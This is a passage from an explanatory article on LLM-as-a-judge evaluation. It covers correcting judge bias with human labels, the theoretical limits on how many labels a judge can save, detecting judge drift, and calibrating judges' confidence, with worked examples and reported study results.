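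To deal with this, Lee and colleagues suggest dividing answers into groups, such as short and long, measuring the judge's errors within each group, and averaging the corrected scores. This works only for features the evaluator has thought of and has enough labels to cover. It is harder to correct for a judge that tends to make the same mistakes as the model it is grading.

Fiedler tested what happens when an evaluator measures a judge's error rates on one model's answers and uses them to correct another model's score. The test compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's.

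Applying a single set of error rates to both models made the mistake worse, widening Qwen's apparent lead to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. An evaluator who saw only this result would be confident that the worse model was better. Measuring the error rates separately for each model gave a Rogan–Gladen estimate of the gap close to zero, but its interval ran from 64 points in Qwen's favour to 53 in Gemma's. The tuned prediction-powered method correctly put Gemma ahead, by 14.9 points, but its interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, just missed the true gap.

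Comparing the two models' J would have revealed the problem in biology, but this check doesn't catch every such error. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction put Qwen 8.9 points ahead when the models were practically tied, and the interval for that lead excluded a tie.

### Tests on simulated and real verdicts

Lee and colleagues tested their intervals on simulated data with the judge from the running example. They varied the true accuracy from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points and ran 10,000 simulations at each step, each with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every step. Intervals based on the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few values where the judge's errors roughly cancelled out. The simulated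 judge had constant error rates by design, so these results confirm the statistics but do not test whether real judges have constant error rates.

They also used real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies to the same request and vote for the better one. They estimated each model's win rate rather than its factual accuracy, but the same formulas apply if a vote for the model counts as a "right answer". They used GPT-4.1-mini to judge six older models. In each of 100 trials, they randomly assigned 10% of the comparisons to the calibration set and the rest to the test set.

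The correction reduced the average error for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the trials. However, the intervals were wide, averaging 18 to 27 percentage points. The trials did not test whether error rates stay constant when an evaluator reuses old labels, because the calibration and test sets were random parts of the same data.

The extra noise made their rankings of the six models less accurate. The table gives the share of trials in which each method recovered the exact order implied by the human votes.

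| Judge | Share of data used for calibration | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

Correction helped the judges whose raw scores ranked the models in the wrong order. GPT-4.1's raw scores usually ranked them correctly, and correction with a small calibration set mostly added noise. Some models' win rates were only about six points apart, so even modest chance errors could swap their ranks. With more labels, correction again improved on the raw scores. The raw scores did worse in that comparison, probably because the test sets were smaller.

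With the same number of human labels, a judge's score after the Rogan–Gladen correction can be more precise than an estimate from human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. Lee and colleagues checked seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of paired replies, so meeting the requirement depends on the task as well as the judge.

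Chen and colleagues compared several methods on newer Chatbot Arena data, in which Claude Opus 4 faced three other models. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, labelled 10% of each set of 414 to 494 comparisons, and calculated 90% intervals over 1,000 random splits. For three of the six judge-opponent pairs, the raw score's interval never contained the true win rate.

The tuned prediction-powered intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, with average widths of 27 to 30 percentage points. Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information. The judges were weak, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given intervals of about 23 to 26 points, so tuning limited how much the poor verdicts widened the intervals but did not make the estimate more precise than using no judge.

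### Which answers should people label?

If the calibration set can have any mix of right and wrong answers, some mixes give a more precise Rogan–Gladen estimate than others. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot of about ten right and ten wrong answers to get rough error rates. The evaluator then divides the remaining labels so that, approximately,

m0 / m1 = (1 / raw score − 1) × √[(1 − q0) / (1 − q1)]

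This rule assigns more labels to wrong answers when the raw score is low or when the judge often accepts wrong answers. In the running example, it assigns 107 labels to wrong answers and 93 to right ones. This reduces the margin with unlimited judged answers only from ±8.9 to ±8.8. If the true accuracy were 10%, the rule would assign 151 labels to wrong answers and 49 to right ones, and the margin would fall from ±13.5 to ±11.1.

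An evaluator can't tell which answers are right before labelling them. When only 10% are right, the evaluator would have to label about 490 random answers to find 49 right ones. The share of right answers among those 490 would estimate the accuracy to within ±2.7 points without a judge. The rule is therefore useful mainly for choosing from answers that already have labels.

Using the judge's verdicts to choose a better mix of answers to label can cause errors in the correction. In the running example, suppose people label 100 answers that the judge accepted and 100 that it rejected. On average, they would find 75 right answers in the first group and 12.5 in the second. Sensitivity would then appear to be 75 / 87.5 = 86% instead of 90%, and specificity 87.5 / 112.5 = 78% instead of 70%. The corrected score would be 59.5%, almost the same as the uncorrected one.

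The labels are still usable if the evaluator weights each group's accuracy by its share of the full test. The judge accepted 60% of all answers and rejected 40%, so the accuracy is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%. With a random sample, the evaluator doesn't need to weight the groups.

People should also label answers that were not used to improve the judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, a 2026 guide, states that the method is valid only if the predictions do not depend on the labelled data used to correct them. The guide covers prediction models in general, but the same problem arises if an evaluator rewrites a judge's prompt until its verdicts match 200 human labels. The judge will probably agree with those labels more often than with new ones, so the measured error rates will be too low.

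### A procedure for reporting a corrected score

The following steps suit an evaluator who wants to know how accurate one model is on one set of questions:

1. Choose the judge's model version, prompt and settings, and use one set of human labels to improve them. Keep those labels out of the calibration set.
2. Run the judge on every answer.
3. Draw a random sample of the same answers for people to label without seeing the judge's verdicts. Two hundred labels give a margin of five or six points with a judge like the one in the example, and halving the margin takes about four times as many.
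4. Calculate the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J on the sample, with intervals. If J is close to zero, use the human labels alone or find a better judge.
5. Correct the score with tuned prediction-powered inference. Use the Rogan–Gladen correction instead if the labels come from a set with a different share of right answers and there is good reason to think that the judge's error rates are the same.
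6. To compare models, label a sample of each model's answers and check whether J differs between them.
7. Publish the raw score, the corrected score and its interval, the judge's error rates, the number of labels, and whether they came from the model being scored.
8. Repeat the check whenever the judge, the model or the kind of question changes.

Most of the seventh step follows Fiedler's reporting checklist. In the same checklist, Fiedler advises evaluators to make weaker claims when J is low or differs between models, rather than choose the correction that gives the most favourable result.

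When only the judge changes, the existing human labels can be reused. The evaluator runs the new judge on the labelled answers to measure its error rates, then on the full test to get its raw score. Combining the new judge's error rates with the old judge's raw score would give a meaningless result.

A company can update a model without announcing it, so an evaluator may not know that the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labelled answers and regularly mixing some of them in with the answers the judge scores. Changes in the product being tested cannot affect these old answers, so a lasting change in their scores suggests that the judge has changed.

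A common way to decide whether a change is large enough to matter is to run a standard statistical test after every new score, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. These chances add up over many tests, and in Li's experiments this method raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge's scores have moved away from the human labels. If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair, so the imaginary winnings are unlikely to ever grow large, however often someone checks them. The method raises an alarm only when the winnings pass a fixed threshold. When Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt instead, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause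 in 110 of 120 runs.

A fixed set of old answers cannot show whether the judge still works well on new kinds of answer. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that an unchanged judge can agree with people less often because users have started asking different questions. Detecting this drop requires fresh labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a recommendation service whose staff label about 300 new items a week, with extra attention to recent additions to its catalogue. In every week of a large trial, the judge agreed with the majority label about as well as individual people did, so the staff never had to retune it for poor agreement. They still found recurring mistakes that had not shown up in the agreement figures.

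## How many human labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method of correcting the judge's score can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. A method is unbiased if its estimates are right on average over many repetitions. The result matters most for new models, which are often better than any judge available to grade them.

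### Why high agreement is not enough

Developers often justify a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. Suppose it agrees with them on 90% of a model's answers. The raw score is ten points too high if all the judge's mistakes are wrong answers it accepted, and ten points too low if they are all right answers it rejected. In general, if the agreement rate is r, the raw score can be off by 1 − r in either direction, provided the model gives enough wrong or right answers for the judge to make that many mistakes.

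These errors can put models in the wrong order. Suppose one model is right 72% of the time and another 70%. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of each model's answers could give the first a raw score of 62% and the second 80%. Agreement alone guarantees the right order only if the true accuracies differ by more than 2 × (1 − r), where r is the agreement rate, which is 20 points here. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so Dorner and colleagues conclude that the guarantee would require over 99% agreement for every model.

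That is the worst case. A judge with low agreement can still rank models correctly if its mistakes don't favour any of them. Dorner and colleagues simulated such a judge on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The judge had the right answer to only 60% of the questions and picked a wrong option at random for the rest, but it ranked the models almost perfectly.

Real judges' mistakes are less random, and they can reverse a ranking completely. Suppose a judge without reference answers grades answers to 100 yes-or-no questions by answering each question itself and accepting any answer that matches its own. It gets 80 right, and two better models get the same 80 right plus some of the other 20.

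| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 85 | 90 |
| Matches on the 80 questions the judge got right | 80 | 80 |
| Matches on the 20 questions the judge got wrong | 15 | 10 |
| Raw score | 95% | 90% |

Model B is better, but the judge gives it the lower score because it rejects correct answers to questions that it got wrong itself. Dorner and colleagues proved that on yes-or-no questions, a judge always reverses the ranking of models that correctly answer every question the judge gets right. Real models don't fit this description exactly, but earlier research on classifiers found that the better of two classifiers is usually right on most of the cases that the worse one gets right.

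With more than two options, the judge and the model can give different wrong answers, so the reversal may be only partial. On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues created a series of fictitious models by replacing more and more of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers with right ones. When they scored these models against GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were right, the ranking was badly wrong. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of the questions, judged the ten best models on a public leaderboard. Its judgments heavily distorted the models' order but did not fully reverse it.

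### The savings factor

An evaluator can remove this bias by labelling a sample of each model's answers, as in prediction-powered inference. The savings factor measures how much the judge then contributes. It is the variance of an estimate from human labels alone, divided by the variance of the estimate that also uses the judge. Doubling the number of labels halves the variance of the estimate from human labels alone, so a savings factor of 2 means that 100 labels with the judge give as precise an estimate as 200 without it.

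If the judge can grade an unlimited number of answers, the best possible savings factor is

savings factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the truth, with 1 standing for an accepted or right answer and 0 for a rejected or wrong one. In terms of the quantities from the previous section,

ρ² = J² × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / [raw score × (1 − raw score)]

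In the running example, J is 0.6, the accuracy is 50% and the raw score is 60%. This gives ρ² = 0.36 × 0.25 / 0.24 = 0.375 and a savings factor of 1 / 0.625 = 1.6, so 200 human labels used with the judge give the same precision as 320 human labels alone.

The formula has a simple explanation. With unlimited verdicts, we would know exactly what share of answers the judge accepts, but people would still have to label answers to find out how many of the accepted ones are right (75% in the example) and how many of the rejected ones are (12.5%). The variance of a single right-or-wrong label is the accuracy times one minus the accuracy, which is 0.25 over all the answers. It is 0.1875 among the accepted answers and about 0.109 among the rejected ones, for an average of 0.156 when weighted by group size. Human labels therefore still have to deal with 62.5% of the original variance.

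In practice, the number of judge verdicts is limited. If people label 200 of the 1,000 answers and the judge grades all 1,000, the savings factor falls to 1.43, so the 200 labels are equivalent to about 286 labels without a judge.

Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can beat tuned prediction-powered inference when each verdict is either "right" or "wrong". The proof assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample and that the method uses only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the questions.

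High agreement does not guarantee any savings either. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and a judge accepts a random 95% of its answers. The judge agrees with people on 90.5% of the answers, and its raw score is correct on average. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth, so the savings factor is 1. The evaluator can't trust the raw score, because only human labels could show that it was correct.

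J predicts the savings better than agreement does. For any judge that does better than chance, ρ² lies between 4 × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) × J² and J. In the running example, these limits are 0.36 and 0.6, which correspond to savings factors of about 1.56 and 2.5. For real judges, Dorner and colleagues found savings factors much closer to the lower limit than the upper.

### The limit of two

By the main theorem, if the judge agrees with the human labels on at least half of the model's answers, but its agreement rate is no higher than the model's accuracy, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the savings factor is at most 2.

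Agreement is used here as a proxy for the judge's accuracy in answering the questions. When a judge grades yes-or-no questions by comparing the model's answers with its own, agreement equals accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, agreement can exceed accuracy, because the judge correctly rejects a wrong answer if its own answer is a different wrong one.

A judge that is exactly as accurate as the model and never accepts a wrong answer comes close to the limit. Suppose the model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge agrees with people on 90% of the 1,000. The judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, and accepts the other 800. Every accepted answer is right, so the only remaining variance is among the 200 rejected answers, half of which are right. The variance falls from 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, for a savings factor of 1.8. For a model with accuracy b,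 the savings factor with such a judge is 2b, so it approaches 2 only as the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

The number of human labels a judge can save depends heavily on the direction of its mistakes. If the judge accepts every wrong answer, the savings factor is at most 1.125 under the theorem's conditions.

The table gives the savings factor for several judges, assuming unlimited verdicts. The figures for FACTS Grounding use the error rates that Google's researchers measured on 320 responses, and the last row is hypothetical.

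| Judge | Model's accuracy | Agreement | Savings factor | 200 labels do the work of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 320 |
| The same judge with a stronger model | 90% | 88% | 1.3 | 264 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash on FACTS Grounding | 79% | 76% | 1.1 | 221 |
| GPT-5 on FACTS Grounding | 79% | 72% | 1.1 | 228 |
| A judge with reference answers | 38% | 98% | 12 | 2,400 |

In the running example, the judge is right more often than the model, so the theorem does not apply, but the savings factor is still below 2. The factor falls further when the same judge grades a stronger model. On FACTS Grounding, where "accuracy" means the share of responses that people found fully supported, either judge would save an evaluator only about one label in ten.

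A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model can save more labels. Dorner and colleagues extended the theorem to this case for models that are right at least half the time. If the judge's error rate is a fraction ε of the model's, the savings factor is at most 2 / ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reach a savings factor of at most 4. To save 90% of the labels, it would have to make at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model.

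This is realistic when grading an answer is much easier than producing one, as it is when the judge has a reference answer. In the SimpleQA check, a reader disagreed with only two of 300 grades, while the models got most of the questions wrong. The last row of the table assumes that such a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 98% and grades a model with GPT-4o's accuracy on SimpleQA. People had to write and check the reference answers, which offsets some of the saving, but the same answers can be used for every model.

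### Savings on real benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible savings factor for many pairs of judges and models. On MMLU, where the judges again used their own answers as the key, the factor reached 2 only when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. For the other pairs, including GPT-4 judging the weaker Llama 3 70B, it was below 2, and often well below.

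On MT-Bench, experts chose the better of two models' replies to the same request, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. The savings factor for estimating a model's win rate was below 2 for all six models, though close to 2 for some. On TruthfulQA, the factor was also below 2, even when the strongest model in the test judged the weakest.

A judge that is weaker overall than the model it judges might be stronger in some subjects, so Dorner and colleagues repeated the MMLU calculation for each of the 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, the savings factor was below 2 in every subject. It exceeded 2 in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4, and in one when Llama did so.

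They also let Llama 3.1 405B give the probability that an answer was right instead of a yes-or-no verdict. This raised the savings factor for every model it judged. The factor rose slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5. Dorner and colleagues proved that a similar limit applies to tuned prediction-powered inference when the judge gives probabilities.

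These models are old, but the limit depends on how the judge compares with the model, so it still applies when a stronger judge grades an equally strong model. The limit also applies to cheap but unreliable verdicts from human graders. If crowd workers make more mistakes than the model, their verdicts can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

### Can knowledge of the judge's errors save more?

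Researchers have since looked for better ways to combine human labels with a judge's verdicts. Chen and colleagues make no assumptions about the size of the judge's errors. They tested maximum likelihood, among other methods, which chooses the accuracy and error rates that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. For yes-or-no verdicts, maximum likelihood is only as precise in large samples as tuned prediction-powered inference, so the same limit applies. The error rates that Chen and colleagues report for their judges on Chatbot Arena data imply savings factors of about 1.02 to 1.28, even with unlimited verdicts.

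Information about the judge from another source can save more labels. The limit exists because the evaluator has to use the human labels to estimate the judge's error rates as well as the model's accuracy. If the evaluator already knew those rates exactly, they could use the Rogan–Gladen formula to estimate the accuracy from the raw score without any new labels, and could make the estimate as precise as they liked by collecting more verdicts from the judge.

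*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives the gain in this ideal case. With n human labels and N further verdicts from the judge, the savings factor is 1 + ρ² × N / n. Each further verdict is worth ρ² of a human label, or 0.375 in the running example. The 800 further verdicts therefore add the equivalent of 300 human labels to the 200 actual ones, for a total of 500 instead of 286.

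But if the assumed error rates are wrong, they cause an error in the estimate that more verdicts can't remove. These rates usually come from labels collected for earlier models, and Fiedler's biology test showed that error rates borrowed from another model can be badly misleading.

A safer option is to assume only that the error rates lie within certain bounds. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, tried this in a test that certifies a model if its error rate is below a chosen limit. The basic test works as follows:

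1. The evaluator estimates the judge's error rates from human labels.
2. From these, the evaluator calculates how many answers the judge would reject if the model were exactly at the limit. For a limit of 10%, the judge in the running example would reject 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 16% of the answers.
3. The evaluator lowers this threshold to allow for chance errors, including those in the estimated rates, so that a model at the limit passes only about 5% of the time.
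4. The model passes if the judge rejects a smaller share of its answers than the lowered threshold.

Without bounds, all of this test's information about the judge has to come from the labels. In simulations with 100 labels and 10,000 verdicts, prediction-powered methods usually certified more of the models that should have passed than this test did. Neither approach did as well as an ideal test that was given the judge's error rates.

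The researchers then set bounds on the estimates of how often the judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. The loosest bounds assumed only that both rates are at least 50%. The tightest kept the estimates within 1% of the true values. The bounds reduced the number of good models that the test failed to certify, especially when there were fewer than 50 labels.

This does not contradict the theorem, because the bounds add information that Dorner and colleagues did not account for. The tight bounds were also unrealistically good, because the researchers could centre them on the true rates using correct labels for their whole datasets, which an ordinary evaluator would not have. If the true rates lie outside the bounds, the test may certify too many bad models.

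Shen and colleagues calculate the bounds from the same human labels, so they don't need outside knowledge. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, first finds a range for each error rate that has a 75% probability of containing the true value, given the labels. It then chooses the most likely accuracy and error rates, keeping the error rates within those ranges. With few labels, the ranges are wide and restrict the estimates only loosely. They narrow as more labels are added.

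The restriction makes the estimate slightly biased but reduces its variance. The theorem covers only unbiased methods, so it does not apply to constrained maximum likelihood. In tests on a classifier of toxic comments and on a chatbot's unsafe replies, the method's mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, was up to about 9% lower than that of the best comparable methods. This modest gain is equivalent to having roughly 10% more labels. Shen and colleagues did not prove that the method works when the same labels both set the bounds and produce the estimate, so the evidence that it does comes from these experiments.

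They achieved larger gains by grouping the answers by confidence level and estimating the judge's error rates separately in each group. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, a reduction that would otherwise require roughly 40% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

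## Can a judge know when its verdict is doubtful?

A corrected score estimates how many of a judge's verdicts are wrong, but it doesn't identify them. In the running example, an evaluator can work out that about 150 of the 600 accepted answers are wrong without knowing which 150. To recheck the doubtful verdicts, the evaluator needs a measure of confidence for each one. There are four common ways to get it:

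- Ask the judge to state its confidence, for example as a number from 0 to 100.
- Read the probabilities that the model computes for the possible verdicts before it writes one. If its internal scores for "right" and "wrong" are r and w, the probability of "right" is e^r / (e^r + e^w). Scores of 3 and 1 give 88%.
- Ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the output. If eight out of ten verdicts are "right", the confidence is 80%.
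- Train a probe, a simple formula that predicts whether a verdict is right from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). This requires labelled verdicts and access to the model's internals.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of confidence calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right verdicts. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

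ECE = sum over all bins of (verdicts in bin / all verdicts) × |share right − average confidence|

The judge in the running example gives 800 right verdicts out of 1,000. Suppose it always states one of three confidence levels:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right verdicts | Share right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 516 | 86% | 9 |
| 80% | 250 | 185 | 74% | 6 |
| 60% | 150 | 99 | 66% | 6 |

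The ECE is 0.6 × 9 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.15 × 6 = 7.8 points. The judge is overconfident at the two higher levels and underconfident at the lowest.

A judge can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify which verdicts are wrong. For example, the judge in the table would have an ECE of zero if it reported 80% confidence every time. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a random right verdict has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 1 if confidence separates right from wrong verdicts perfectly and 0.5 if confidence is uninformative. This judge's AUROC is 0.62.

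### How overconfident are judges?

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs, each with one correct answer and one that is subtly wrong. The table gives some of their results for stated confidence.

| Judge | Share right | ECE in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 |
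| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 74 |

GPT-4o's ECE was even higher, at 45 points with token probabilities and 47 with repeated sampling. Some of these figures may exaggerate the problem. Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right, so Mistral-Nemo's 20% suggests that the scoring penalised other things besides wrong choices, perhaps including verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped.

Newer judges are more accurate, but they still make confident errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra chose correctly on 93% of the JudgeBench pairs. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was wrong only 2% of the time, but those errors made up a quarter of all its errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 68% of its errors at that level of confidence.

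Judges did much worse without a source or reference to check answers against. Li and colleagues gave three judges 200 prose answers under this condition. GPT-5.4 judged 56% of them correctly, with an average confidence of 96%, and GPT-4.1 mini judged 54% correctly, with 94% confidence. JEV, a commercial service that returns only a verdict and its probabilities, also judged 54% correctly, with 91% confidence. JEV's AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence was no better than chance for finding its errors.

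Overconfidence also affects models that answer questions rather than judge answers. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna on legal multiple-choice questions that had no correct option. The model picked an option 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. Greater accuracy does not guarantee better calibration. When *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

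Probes can be better calibrated than a judge's stated confidence. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the PPE datasets, which cover correctness and human preferences, and also tested them on two datasets not used in training. The table gives the ECE in points with Llama 70B as the judge.

| Test set | Stated confidence | Majority of ten verdicts | Probe |
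|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correctness | 13.1 | 20.2 | 2.5 |
| PPE, preferences | 12.1 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| JudgeBench | 14.5 | 22.4 | 7.7 |
| RewardBench | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.7 |

The probe did worse than the other methods on RewardBench, an easier set of answer pairs. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probe's caution, because a judge that is nearly always sure looks well calibrated when it is nearly always right. Combining several signals may also help. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes a method that combines a model's internal certainty with the consistency of its reasoning, and reports that the method had a lower ECE than stated confidence on three fact-checking datasets.

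### Adjusting confidence with human labels

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence with a single number, T, chosen to fit a set of labelled verdicts. It works on odds, so 95% confidence becomes 19 to 1:

adjusted odds = (original odds)^(1/T)

With T = 1.5, the confidence levels in the three-bin table change from 95%, 80% and 60% to about 88%, 72% and 57%. The ECE falls from 7.8 to 3.0 points, although the judge becomes more underconfident at the lowest level. Platt scaling is similar but fits two numbers instead of one. Neither method normally changes how the verdicts rank by confidence, so an uninformative confidence score stays uninformative.

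These adjustments may not carry over to new tasks. The best temperature for JEV was 0.65 on RewardBench, which raises confidence, but 4.45 on HaluEval, which lowers it sharply. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested transfers between eight kinds of task. Platt scaling fitted on one task did harm in 34% of cases when applied to another. Temperature scaling fitted on just 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9%.

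They also proved that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels from that task or further assumptions, because two tasks can look identical and differ only in which answers are right. Most of their judges were small, and their labels came mainly from automatic rules rather than people.

### Correcting confidence group by group

A judge can be well calibrated on average but not for particular kinds of answer. Suppose it gives 100 verdicts with 80% confidence, half on short answers and half on long ones. If 45 of the 50 verdicts on short answers are right and 35 of the 50 on long answers are, then 80 of the 100 are right and the judge looks perfectly calibrated. But it is ten points underconfident about short answers and ten points overconfident about long ones. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it adjusts every 80% confidence in the same way, whatever the length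 of the answer.

*A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes a correction for many groups at once, using an approach called multicalibration. The judge's task is to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. CaLLM works as follows:

1. The judge compares each pair and states its confidence that a person would prefer the first answer.
2. Another program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and takes the difference between the two lists.
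3. An algorithm searches labelled comparisons for patterns in these differences and in the judge's confidence that go with confidence that is too high or too low. It then adjusts the confidence to reduce these errors.
4. The adjusted confidence determines the verdict, so a large enough adjustment reverses it.

In the example, a successful correction would raise the confidence to 90% for short answers and lower it to 70% for long ones. No one has to specify that length matters, provided the error can be detected from the numbers the algorithm receives.

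The researchers tested CaLLM on five datasets, with Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B as the main judge. The median reduction in calibration error was about 64% for errors related to the order of the answers, 60% for those related to their length, and 46% for those related to whether they came from the judge's own model family. The judge's accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Giving the algorithm the group each comparison belonged to reduced the errors further, by about a third on average for length.

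Several of the competing methods used no human labels, but CaLLM also beat calibration methods that used labels to make one overall correction. CaLLM needs many labels to work well. The remaining error related to answer order was 2.8% on the largest dataset, which offered up to about 59,000 labelled comparisons to learn from, and 13.4% on the smallest, which offered fewer than 600. The researchers also warn that the method protects rare groups less well and may miss patterns that the numerical representation does not capture.

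CaLLM's main limitation for measuring factual accuracy is that its labels are preferences. If people prefer long answers even when they contain errors, CaLLM will train the judge to predict that preference. An evaluator would need correctness labels, and the study did not test CaLLM on single answers marked right or wrong.

### Accepting only the confident verdicts

Selective judging uses confidence to decide which verdicts to accept. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a version for comparing pairs of answers:

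1. People label a calibration set, usually of about 500 pairs.
2. The evaluator chooses a maximum rate of disagreement with people, such as 10%.
3. Starting with a very high confidence threshold, the evaluator counts the disagreements among verdicts above it and calculates an upper limit for the true rate that allows for chance.
4. The evaluator lowers the threshold step by step and stops before that limit exceeds the maximum.
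5. The judge's verdict stands if its confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise a stronger judge, with its own threshold, takes over. If no judge is confident enough, the pair can go to a person.

For example, 16 disagreements in 200 verdicts is a rate of 8%, but the upper limit is about 11%, so the threshold fails. With 12 disagreements, the upper limit is about 9%, so the threshold passes.

Jung and colleagues measure the judge's confidence by prompting it several times with different examples of human preferences and averaging the resulting probabilities. On the TL;DR set of article summaries, this method reduced GPT-4-turbo's expected calibration error (ECE) from about 20 points to 4.

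They set up the method so that, in at least 90% of repetitions with new calibration sets, the accepted verdicts would agree with people at the chosen rate. They checked this in 1,000 random splits of the data:

| Dataset | Target agreement | Share of verdicts accepted | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | 80% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

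Taking GPT-4's token probabilities at face value worked much worse. On TL;DR, accepting all verdicts to which it assigned at least 90% probability reached 90% agreement in only 42% of the splits.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration pairs are a random sample of the same kind of data as the test. Jung and colleagues also calibrated on some models' answers and tested on others', and the method still met its target more than 90% of the time. Larger changes in the data could break the guarantee, so *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026), which describes a related method, recommends watching for them and recalibrating. The guarantee also covers only the average of the accepted verdicts, so disagreement could be far more common for long answers than for short ones. The accepted verdicts alone cannot supply a model's score, because the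 cases a judge is unsure about are usually harder.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applied the same idea to factual correctness. The judge first gives a verdict from its own knowledge, searches the web if that verdict is too uncertain, and abstains if the new verdict is still too uncertain. The table shows the share of verdicts accepted when Qwen3-14B judged answers from Llama 3.1 70B.

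| Question set | 10% errors allowed | 20% allowed | 20% allowed, without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 46% | 100% | 84% |
| Natural Questions | 5% | 51% | 12% |
| HotpotQA | 7% | 53% | 24% |

Web search helped a lot, but under the stricter limit of 5% errors, the judge accepted only 12% of verdicts on TriviaQA and almost none on the other two sets. Stronger judges might accept more, since Badshah and colleagues used only models with up to 14 billion parameters. Another language model produced their correctness labels by comparing answers with references, so the guarantee depends on how accurately that model graded the answers.

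### When the judge is confidently wrong

In the three-bin table, 84 of the judge's 200 wrong verdicts have 95% confidence. If people recheck the 400 verdicts with lower confidence, they will find the remaining 116 mistakes, compared with about 80 if they recheck 400 verdicts at random. Temperature scaling doesn't help them find the 84 high-confidence mistakes, because it lowers the confidence of right and wrong verdicts alike.

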